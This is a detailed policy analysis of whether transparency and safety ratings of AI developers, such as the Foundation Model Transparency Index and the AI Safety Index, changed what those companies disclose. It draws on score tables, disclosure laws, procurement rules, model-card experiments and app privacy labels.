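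Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use a game between two companies to work out how developers would respond. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular job, such as reading medical scans. A regulator announces a threshold θ on a scale of openness from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it. A generalist that stays below the threshold pays p, the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

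For the generalist, opening the model means extra work on documentation and safe release, as well as giving up some revenue from charging for access. In return it gains some reputation and saves some of the cost of running the model for customers. If it would otherwise keep the model closed, meeting the threshold pays only when

p ≥ θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards and also stands for the revenue. The generalist's share of that revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is ε, and the cost of running the model is c.

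Suppose a strong model has α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 1.2, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The bracket is then about 1.47. With a threshold halfway up the scale, the generalist opens the model if staying closed would cost it at least 0.73. A threshold of 0.9 raises that minimum to 1.32. For a weak model, with α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.2, the minimum at the halfway threshold is only 0.09. An exemption large enough to persuade the maker of a weak model to open it may therefore be too small to persuade the maker of a strong one.

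Qiu and colleagues find that if the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off. If the threshold and penalty are both extreme, the generalist withdraws the model. A well-chosen rule can benefit both companies when the model is weak, because openness lets the specialist make improvements that increase their shared revenue. When the model is strong, the rule can still produce more openness and better adapted models, but it leaves the generalist worse off.

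A regulator should check how much the exemption is worth to developers before raising an openness standard. If closed models face only light duties, the main effect of a strict definition of open source will be that developers of strong models stop trying to meet it. A lax definition encourages the open-washing that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse described.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the game treats openness as a single number, includes no competing generalists and assumes that more openness is generally good, so it cannot account for the danger of releasing a powerful model. They add that companies might aim for a threshold even when the penalty is small, because they expect competitors to meet it. In that case, a grade could influence companies more than its legal value suggests.

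### Where legal duties fall short

Legislatures often weaken disclosure duties before passing them. As first drafted, AB 2013 required a description of training data. Shen and colleagues report that industry groups objected that the terms were vague and would expose trade secrets. Lawmakers reduced the description to "a high-level summary", accepted general ranges in place of exact figures, added exemptions and confined the law to generative AI. The final law requires less disclosure than the transparency index does, and the developers who wrote two paragraphs can truthfully say they complied. None of the duties in the table above covers the training costs that IBM volunteered to the index team.

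Laws that hold companies to their own promises can have a similar effect. A developer that faces a $1 million penalty for breaking a commitment has a reason to write vaguer ones. The frameworks that appeared before the deadlines contain few numerical thresholds. This may be because lawyers anticipated the penalties, or simply because the thresholds are hard to set.

Honest disclosure can also cost a company far more than silence, because it invites lawsuits. The maximum civil penalty for failing to disclose under AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation. A developer that expected disclosure to bring one extra copyright claim worth $10,000 could save money by breaking the law, depending on how a court counted violations. Private plaintiffs can do little about this, because they would have to show that they lost money through the missing disclosure rather than the copying itself. Shen and colleagues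 want a named agency with an adequate budget, and penalties in proportion to the offence. The EU comes much closer to meeting these conditions than California does.

Finally, voluntary schemes have helped work out much of what a disclosure law should require. When lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, the transparency index had been scoring developers for three months on whether they disclosed the size and make-up of their data and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The law requires many of the same disclosures. This overlap does not prove that its drafters copied the index, since researchers had been proposing "nutrition labels" for datasets since 2018.

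SB 53 has a clearer link to the people behind the index. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert group, which set out the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires also began as voluntary policies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to maintain them.

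Raters may still have work to do once disclosure is compulsory. Shen and colleagues expect few consumers to read descriptions of training data, and those who do may find no alternative to switch to, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can. Shen's group wants laws to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the documents for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin already does this when it grades the summaries that EU law requires. The lab cannot make a developer publish a summary, but it can show the Commission which summaries omit information the template requires.

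## What AI developers did after they were graded

Raters have scored the leading AI developers seven times since 2023. The transparency index appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and the *AI Safety Index* in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Average scores on both rose at first and later slipped. It is fairly easy to find out what developers did after each edition, but much harder to tell whether the grades were the reason.

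The table gives the transparency scores of every company that the index team scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
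| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

### The rise in 2024

The average score rose by 21 points in seven months, but the team scored ten developers in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The eight developers scored in both editions give a fairer measure, and they gained 19 points on average. Their gains varied widely. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, the group behind StarCoder gained 32 and Amazon gained 29, while the other five averaged about eight, including OpenAI, which gained one.

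Because companies now wrote their own reports, some of the gains could have come from documents that the researchers had missed the year before. Bommasani and colleagues therefore marked all information that had not been public when the process began. Developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without it, the average would have been about 44. Roughly two-thirds of the rise therefore came from new disclosure, and the rest came from better reporting and a different set of companies.

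Some of the new information was easy to give. Developers' share of the available points on data labour went from 17 to 50 percent, largely because several of them, including Microsoft and Mistral, stated that they used no outside data workers. Without those developers the figure was 36 percent. Other disclosures were more substantial. Six companies published new information about the computing power they had used, and Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Developers' share of the points on access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent.

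The team scored three companies on the same model both times, so a new product can't explain any change in their scores. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. About half of AI21's final 75 points came from information it released during the process.

The increase in disclosure is harder to attribute to the earlier grade. Bommasani and colleagues looked for the pattern seen in the face recognition audits, where companies named in the first audit improved and the others did not. Eight of the 14 developers in 2024 had been graded in 2023, or had a member that had been. If that grade had led them to disclose more, they should have scored well above the six newcomers, but they were only one point ahead.

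The six newcomers and the eight developers graded in 2023 had all answered the same 100 questions and then corresponded with the team for weeks, so being asked seems to have mattered more than having been graded. The comparison is rough because three of the six newcomers had open models, compared with three of the other eight, and developers of open models tend to score higher. All six newcomers could also study the 2023 results before they answered. Two other companies graded in 2023, Cohere and Inflection, refused to take part in 2024, so the eight include only developers willing to return.

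Bommasani and colleagues concluded only that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency, alongside other pressures. They also warned that transparency had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

### Breaking down the fall in 2025

In December 2025 the average score fell from 57.9 to 40.7. Four things had changed since the previous edition: which companies were graded, the questions, who wrote the reports, and what the companies were willing to disclose. The published scores are enough to work out how much the change in companies affected the average.

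| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers scored in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine of them that the team scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall came from the change in which companies the index covered. The five developers that left, including the StarCoder group with a score of 85, had averaged 63. The four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Treating the whole fall as a decline in AI companies' transparency overstates the decline almost threefold.

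Among the nine companies that were scored twice, scores fell by an average of six points. Seven companies lost points and two gained. Stanford CRFM points out that the losses varied widely. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four each lost fewer than ten. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16.

This smaller fall is partly due to who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but left the index team to compile them in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own both times lost only two points on average, though that figure depends heavily on IBM. Anthropic corresponded with the team at length about the draft, and Wan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it put more or less effort into transparency than the year before.

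Mistral's score reflects both its failure to write a report and a change in its flagship model. The team scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, in 2024 and Medium 3, which is closed, in 2025. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for data, computing and other resources. Some of that loss came from a change in business strategy, and some may have come from missing information that Mistral would have supplied if it had filled in the form.

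The effect of the harder questions is the most difficult to isolate, because only nine of the 100 stayed the same. They probably lowered most scores. But the seven companies that wrote their own reports all faced the same new questions, and their score changes ranged from a 29-point loss for Meta to a 31-point gain for IBM. Harder questions cannot explain why these two companies, four points apart the year before, were now 64 points apart.

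### Information that companies stopped publishing

At least some of the fall occurred because companies disclosed less. Wan and colleagues compared what companies wrote on indicators that had not changed, and found several cases in which a company no longer answered a question it had once answered.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and how the company warns, suspends or bans users. The o3 card says little more than that the model can refuse to generate an image. Meta had previously reported training on 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. It had also listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

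AI21 Labs is the most discouraging example, because its score had risen more than any other developer's in 2024. Its disclosures that year included, apparently for the first time, the carbon emitted in training its model. In 2025 it left out that figure, the energy and computing used, and the size of its dataset, and instead referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes.

These comparisons are between different models, and the older documents still exist. OpenAI never promised to describe o3 as it had described GPT-4. Even so, a customer could learn less about the current model in 2025 than in 2024. A company may disclose something to a rater about one model but not about the next, so the rater has to obtain the same disclosure again each year.

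Fewer companies agreed to take part in 2025. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the team approached (74 percent) wrote reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 (30 percent) did, and all seven had done so before. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined, and Stability AI did not reply. One company said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses too.

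The developers that stayed became more open about what they were withholding. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, saying that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods and that no standard method existed for reporting environmental effects. These responses earn no points, but outsiders can dispute the reasons and ask why IBM and Writer were able to publish figures that Google did not.

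The 2025 process also produced some new disclosures. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their security measures. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to statements that companies made for the index.

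### Why large developers end up in the middle

Past scores fit Wan and colleagues' suspicion that Frontier Model Forum members care only about avoiding a very low rank. In 2023, the five members in the index scored between 12 points (Amazon) and 54 (Meta). In 2025, they scored between 31 and 46. Amazon, which had ranked last of all ten developers in 2023, gained 27 points, while Meta and OpenAI, which had scored highest in the group, lost 23 and 13.

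The same pattern could arise without any such motive. A very high or very low score is usually partly due to chance, such as which model the team selected or which documents its researchers found. The next score is likely to be closer to the average even if the company has changed nothing. Forum members also face similar lawsuits and compete for the same customers, so they may make similar decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same verdict on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' answers.

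Nor do all prominent developers avoid the bottom. Mistral and xAI scored 18 and 14 and left the index team to write their reports.

The choice of companies in a ranking may affect how much pressure it puts on each of them. Meta scored 31 points in 2025, which would have put it last in 2024, when the lowest score was 33. But four companies scored below it in 2025, three of them new to the ranking. Adding weak performers may make an established company more comfortable disclosing less.

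### Four editions of safety grades

The safety index covered six companies in its first edition and nine by July 2026. The table compares the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), with the two most recent ones. It lists Zhipu AI under its current name, Z.ai.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
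| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The six original companies averaged 1.25 in the first edition, 1.74 a year later and 1.63 in July 2026. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower the second time and Meta scored higher. Some of the changes were trivial, such as OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C after its average fell by 0.03.

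The companies that answer the institute's survey have changed too. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered in July 2025, when the institute graded seven companies. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight answered for the December edition. Five companies also answered in July 2026, but Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out. Meta rose in that edition's ranking and xAI fell.

These grade changes are hard to interpret because answering the survey can itself improve a grade. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+, and xAI's fell from a C to a D. Survey participation can't fully explain these changes, because reviewers also credited Meta with more testing and a more detailed safety framework, and they criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children.

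### Information sharing and existential safety

The safety index grades developers separately on disclosure and on preparation for very advanced AI, so it offers a rough test of whether developers that do better on one also do better on the other. The grades for December 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The first edition called the disclosure domain "transparency and communication", so its disclosure grades are not strictly comparable with later ones.

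| Company | Information sharing: December 2024, December 2025, July 2026 | Existential safety: December 2024, December 2025, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+, A-, B+ | D+, D, D+ |
| OpenAI | D-, B, B- | D-, D, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D, C, B- | D, D, D |
| Meta | F, D-, D+ | F, F, F |
| Z.ai | C, C-, D | F, F, F |
| xAI | C, C, D | F, F, F |

Over time, the developers got better at disclosure but improved little in their preparation for existential risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each rose two full letter grades for information sharing in 19 months, and Google DeepMind rose nearly as much. For existential safety, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ended with the same grades they started with, and OpenAI rose from a D- to a D+.

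A more hopeful result is that the three companies that share the most information are also the only ones graded above F for existential safety. But some correlation would appear even if disclosure and careful practice were unrelated, because the same panel grades both domains from the same evidence, and a company that keeps its plan secret will look like a company with no plan.

The lack of progress on existential safety may also have little to do with disclosure. Reviewers doubted the main technical approaches, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". If nobody yet knows how to control a very advanced system, no company can earn a high grade by publishing more or trying harder.

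### Policies published after a grade

The most persuasive evidence that a rater influences companies would be a company that published a policy soon after receiving a low grade on that subject. OpenAI's whistleblower policy looks at first like such a case. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy.

Embarrassment over a scandal led OpenAI to publish its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) before any safety grades existed. The copy OpenAI supplied to the institute dates from October 2024, two months before the first grades. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, OpenAI published the policy after revelations about agreements that severely restricted what departing staff could say about the company. The institute's notes on OpenAI's record (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also describe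 resignations over safety and a June 2024 campaign for a "right to warn".

A revised version followed on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). That was about six weeks after the December grades and less than two weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, so the timing cannot show which of them, if either, influenced the revision.

Anthropic is a better candidate for a company that disclosed more because it was graded. In its survey answers for the December 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), it said that it had a whistleblower policy but kept it private. The survey asked companies in that position to explain why, which may well have helped, and by June 2026 the policy was public. But Anthropic already had the best overall grade, so it was not reacting to a bad one, and SB 53, which had come into force in the meantime, is another possible explanation. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI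 were still the only two of the nine companies with a published whistleblower policy, and none of the companies with failing grades had one.

Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks since each received an F in that domain in December 2024. However, at the Seoul summit earlier that year, leading developers had already promised to write them, and the institute itself links the latest versions to approaching legal deadlines. Z.ai has been in all four editions and still has no framework. It nevertheless received a D- in July 2026, with some credit for signing general safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team.

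### Weaker pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's most serious finding in July 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments in their earlier safety frameworks to pause development if a model approached specified levels of danger. The institute reports that Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves less cautiously, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

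One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet in the same edition, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

The panel had reasons for its generosity, because Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine companies' policies. It defined thresholds, named an officer responsible for applying it, and provided for outside review of risk reports, all of which make it easier to hold the company to account. But nobody outside the panel can see how much the experts deducted for the abandoned commitment. A manager at Anthropic who looked only at the letter grade would conclude that the added detail had more than made up for abandoning it. This is a very clear example of what sceptics of grading worry about, though it concerns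 one company and a change of one step on the scale.

Competition explains the retreat better than any reaction to the grades. Reviewers observed that every published framework lets a developer apply its rules less strictly when rivals don't apply similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Each company fears that pausing alone would hand the lead to a rival, which would do it far more harm than a poor grade. Axios quoted Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" even as they acknowledged the danger.

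### Other reasons to disclose or stay silent

Developers respond to many pressures besides grades, and some of these have left clearer traces.

Lawsuits can either increase or reduce what a company discloses. In 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about conversations with users in distress, a subject on which Wan and colleagues say it discloses much more than Anthropic. The transparency index had no indicator for this subject, so OpenAI could not have published the addendum to raise its score. A more likely reason is the lawsuit it was facing over the suicide of Adam Raine, whose family blamed ChatGPT. Litigation has had the opposite effect on disclosure about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, which gives every developer a reason to say less about where its data came from.

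The law has already changed what some companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework after the EU's Code of Practice had listed it as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues think the Code arrived too late to affect how much companies disclosed in 2025. Companies that signed the Code scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't, but the difference shrinks to about four without IBM. The next edition should offer a better test because the team matched its questions on data to the template for summaries required by EU law. If scores for data rise while scores on subjects outside the law do not, most of the rise can be attributed to the law.

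Competition for customers encourages some disclosures and discourages others. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only four tested a model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

The type of customer may matter even more. Wan and colleagues regard the performance of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. All three sell mainly to businesses, as does Amazon, and all four have gained at least 16 points since their first scores. Of the other five companies in the first table, Anthropic gained ten points, Google gained one, and OpenAI, Meta and Mistral lost between 13 and 37. These scores are consistent with the grade having worked only on companies whose customers care about it, but also with those customers having obtained the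 information without it.

### Chinese releases and the missing comparison group

Developers may disclose little about safety when few outsiders press them. In an October 2026 count, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that 31 of the models had a published safety result specific to that model. For nine of those 31, or 1.1 percent of all 857 models, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

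Three of the nine companies have received grades from the transparency or safety index. Z.ai has had safety grades since December 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have had grades from both raters. Neither rater has graded Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. Baidu declined to take part in the transparency index.

The totals don't show whether grades helped, because they combine graded companies with ungraded ones and include several years of releases from before any of the nine had a grade. Companies may also have tested models without publishing the results, since Chinese rules require some security assessments before a service launches, and a company may have reported to a regulator instead of the public. But the baseline is so low that even a modest effect would be easy to see. If Z.ai had begun to publish results for one release in five after its first grade, the change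 would stand out.

To look for such an effect, a researcher would split the count by company and date. Suppose the three graded companies published results for 2 percent of their releases before their first grades and 8 percent afterwards, while the other six went from 2 percent to 6 percent over the same period. The graded companies' rate rose by six percentage points, but it would probably have risen by four without the grades, so the grades could account for at most two.

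Even this calculation is valid only if graded and ungraded companies would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is unlikely, because raters grade the most prominent companies, which also face more press coverage, lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. A better comparison would use companies that just missed being graded. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard of models, so a developer slightly below the cut-off should resemble one slightly above it. But the index covers only nine companies, so very few would be close enough to the cut-off to compare.

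Raters could get around the shortage of companies by comparing indicators instead. The transparency team could write 150 indicators, choose 100 at random to publish and score, and track the other 50 without publishing them. Each company would then be compared with itself, so its lawyers, customers and rivals would be the same for both sets. If developers began to disclose more on the published indicators than on the hidden ones, the index would be the only plausible reason.

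## Who acts on a grade

A low grade harms a developer only if somebody it depends on reacts. Raters hope that customers, investors, journalists and lawmakers will react, but there are few documented cases. Most of the evidence is about how people respond to disclosure in general, so it applies to grades only indirectly.

### Business customers

Companies that sell AI mainly to other businesses scored far higher than the rest in the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues classed each of the 13 companies as consumer-facing if it offered only a consumer app, enterprise-facing if it offered only an API for its model, and hybrid if it offered both. The averages below come from the published scores.

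| Type of company | Members | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 |
| Hybrid | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.3 |
| Consumer | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 |

The gap is widest for the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. Stanford CRFM reports that the four enterprise companies averaged about five times as many points on those indicators as the other nine.

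Customer demand is one possible reason. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from and which safety tests the developer ran. IBM's advertising warns that some models were "trained on pirated data", which shows that IBM thinks its customers care about the source of the data. Wan and colleagues also suggest customer demand as an explanation, but they have no data from customers and describe no purchase that depended on a disclosure.

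Another possible reason is that all four enterprise companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. That can't account for the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote reports and averaged only 36. The enterprise group also includes only companies that were willing to take part, and at least one enterprise-focused company declined.

Enterprise companies may also have less to hide. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, and IBM's figure was similar. A company gives away less by explaining how it built a cheap model. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing power. Amazon sells to businesses but also competes with the largest developers, and it discloses about as little as they do. It earned 17 percent of the points for acquiring data and 11 percent for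 computing, while Google earned 33 and 11 percent.

The hybrid companies' scores are further evidence against strong customer demand for disclosure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also sell their models to businesses, but they scored between 35 and 46. If business customers commonly refused to buy from secretive developers, these three would have a strong reason to disclose more. Perhaps disclosure helps a smaller seller stand out, while customers who want the most capable model accept whatever its developer publishes.

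### What buyers ask for in writing

Purchasing rules are better evidence of demand than scores are. The US government's rule for buying large language models is the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Federal agencies must ask a seller for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
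- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad output.

Agencies should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. This gives disclosure documents a financial value that no AI grade has. But the rule doesn't mention any grade or index, and it is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral.

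The rule also requires little that developers don't already publish. All 13 companies in the transparency index, including those that scored 14, disclose which uses of their models they permit and forbid. An agency may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or whether any training took place abroad. Where possible, it should avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. When an agency buys through a reseller, what it learns depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

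Other public buyers seem to ask for even less. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that public buyers rarely take AI-specific considerations into account, and that agencies may not ask about bias testing or access to training data. The Open Contracting Partnership, which works to improve public procurement, advises buyers to consider how transparent a vendor is, but this doesn't show whether they do.

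Nemko Digital has based a guide for business buyers on the 2025 transparency index. Nemko calls the index "a report card on corporate transparency" and warns that it does not show whether a model is accurate. The company sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in making buyers careful. At least one adviser therefore uses the index, but such advice is much weaker than a contract that sets a minimum score.

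Hospitals are unusual because a federal rule gave them a detailed label without their having to ask for one. The rule, which the government completed in late 2023, required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label because they included a tool's intended patients, known risks and training data.

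In January 2026 the federal health department proposed to "fully remove" its model card requirements, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary from the department's health technology office (ONC). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. As of August, the change was still a proposal.

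The requirement had been in effect for only about a year, which is little time to show a benefit to patients. Still, if nobody records how buyers use the information that AI developers disclose, an official who dislikes a disclosure requirement can likewise say that it has no proven use.

### People who download models

Researchers have directly tested the response to better documentation only among programmers who download models from Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 43 percent had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

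That doesn't show that cards attract users, because a developer with a popular model has more reason to write a card, and a well-funded team can produce both a better model and better documentation. Liang and colleagues therefore added detailed cards to 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models, each of which had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

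The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They also tracked 92 similar models that received no new card, because downloads might have risen or fallen anyway. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a very popular model would not dominate the result, and then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after)

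Y is a model's adjusted downloads. "Treated" is 1 for a model that received a card and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 for the later period. β₂ is the change among models without new cards. β₃ is the extra change among models with new cards, the estimated effect of the card.

The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart, with very different results.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95 percent confidence interval | Change in comparison models |
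|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2 percent | −1.5 to +5.9 | +2.4 percent |
| Second | 16 | +29.0 percent | +10.6 to +47.5 | No significant change |

The average rise across all 42 models is about 12 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. This is a weak explanation, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both batches and should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, chance could easily have produced much of the difference. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for larger randomised studies.

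Even if the 29 percent is real, it may have little to do with honesty about risks. A card can explain how to install and run a model, which makes the model easier to use whether or not the card lists any faults. To test whether users reward honesty, researchers would have to give some models a card with practical instructions and others the same card plus a section on limitations.

Developers write the sections that help users most. In 2022, 74 percent of model cards had a section on training, but only 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 percent covered limitations and 47 percent covered evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90 percent gave the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation measures. About 60 percent listed uses the model was not meant for,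 and about 20 percent discussed interpretability, or how people can work out why a model produces its answers.

These studies suggest that people who download models may reward useful documentation, but the studies contain no evidence that downloaders reward safety disclosures. The site also shows downloaders the developer's own description rather than a rater's grade, so they may never see one.

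### Consumers and Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each new or updated app. The label lists the kinds of data an app collects and says whether the developer links them to the user's identity or uses them for tracking. Google introduced a similar label for Android apps in April 2022. Neither label carries a grade, but people can read them when choosing an app, an advantage AI grades lack.

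Apple's labels are often wrong. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites an examination of 1,759 apps in which 80 percent of those claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracker library, which is outside software that can follow users' activity. It also cites a study that compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data the apps sent, in which 67 percent of the apps failed to disclose their practices accurately.

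A tracking library shows only that an app could collect data, since the developer may have switched it off. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) therefore also examined which companies the apps contacted. On average, apps that claimed to collect nothing contained 1.8 tracking libraries and contacted 2.5 tracking companies, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for other apps. These claims were often false, but they usually indicated less tracking. A shopper could have used the labels to choose the better of two apps, but not to be sure that an app collected no data.

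Some of the errors are probably innocent. *Goodbye Tracking?* points out that developers often don't know what the outside software in their apps collects. Others may just want to finish the form. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps over 15 months and concluded that many developers may see the label as an obstacle to getting an app into the store. Still, developers disclosed some unflattering facts. Free apps were more likely than paid ones to report collecting data and tracking users.

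These studies compared labels with apps, so they don't show how many people read a label before downloading an app. They also provide little evidence that the labels reduced data collection. A developer can get a cleaner label by collecting less data or by reporting less of it, and because so many labels are inaccurate, a cleaner label doesn't show which the developer did.

*Goodbye Tracking?* suggests that Apple could catch many errors by scanning apps' code automatically. Raters cannot check an AI developer's claims about a closed model's training data this way.

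### Experiments on AI labels

Fischer and colleagues cite one experiment in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of an effect. They report one proposed explanation, that a label makes the most difference for a moderately trustworthy system because people who already consider a system excellent or dreadful have less use for the label. If that applies to developers, a grade would influence customers' opinion of a little-known company more than that of a famous one.

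The interviews that Fischer and colleagues conducted can't settle who acts on a grade. Nobody had to choose a product or spend money. Eleven of the 16 participants described themselves as AI engineers or experts, and only one as a beginner. They had volunteered, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. The labels described two image recognition models. Participants said the labels would help people without technical training make decisions, and seeing energy use on a label made them think more about it, but some misunderstood parts of the labels.

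Trust is also a poor measure of a label's value. If every label makes people trust a product more, even a developer with a D gains from displaying its grade. A useful grade would lower trust in a careless developer and raise it in a careful one. An experiment could test this by showing three groups the same chatbot with an A, a D or no label, and recording how many people in each group keep using it.

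### Investors, employees and journalists

Investors could hurt a developer more than almost any other audience, but there is little sign that they use the grades. Wan and colleagues give no example of an investor who acted on the transparency index. The scores also give little evidence of pressure from shareholders. The five publicly traded companies in the 2025 index (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta) averaged 46 points and the other eight averaged 37, but without IBM the publicly traded average drops to 34.

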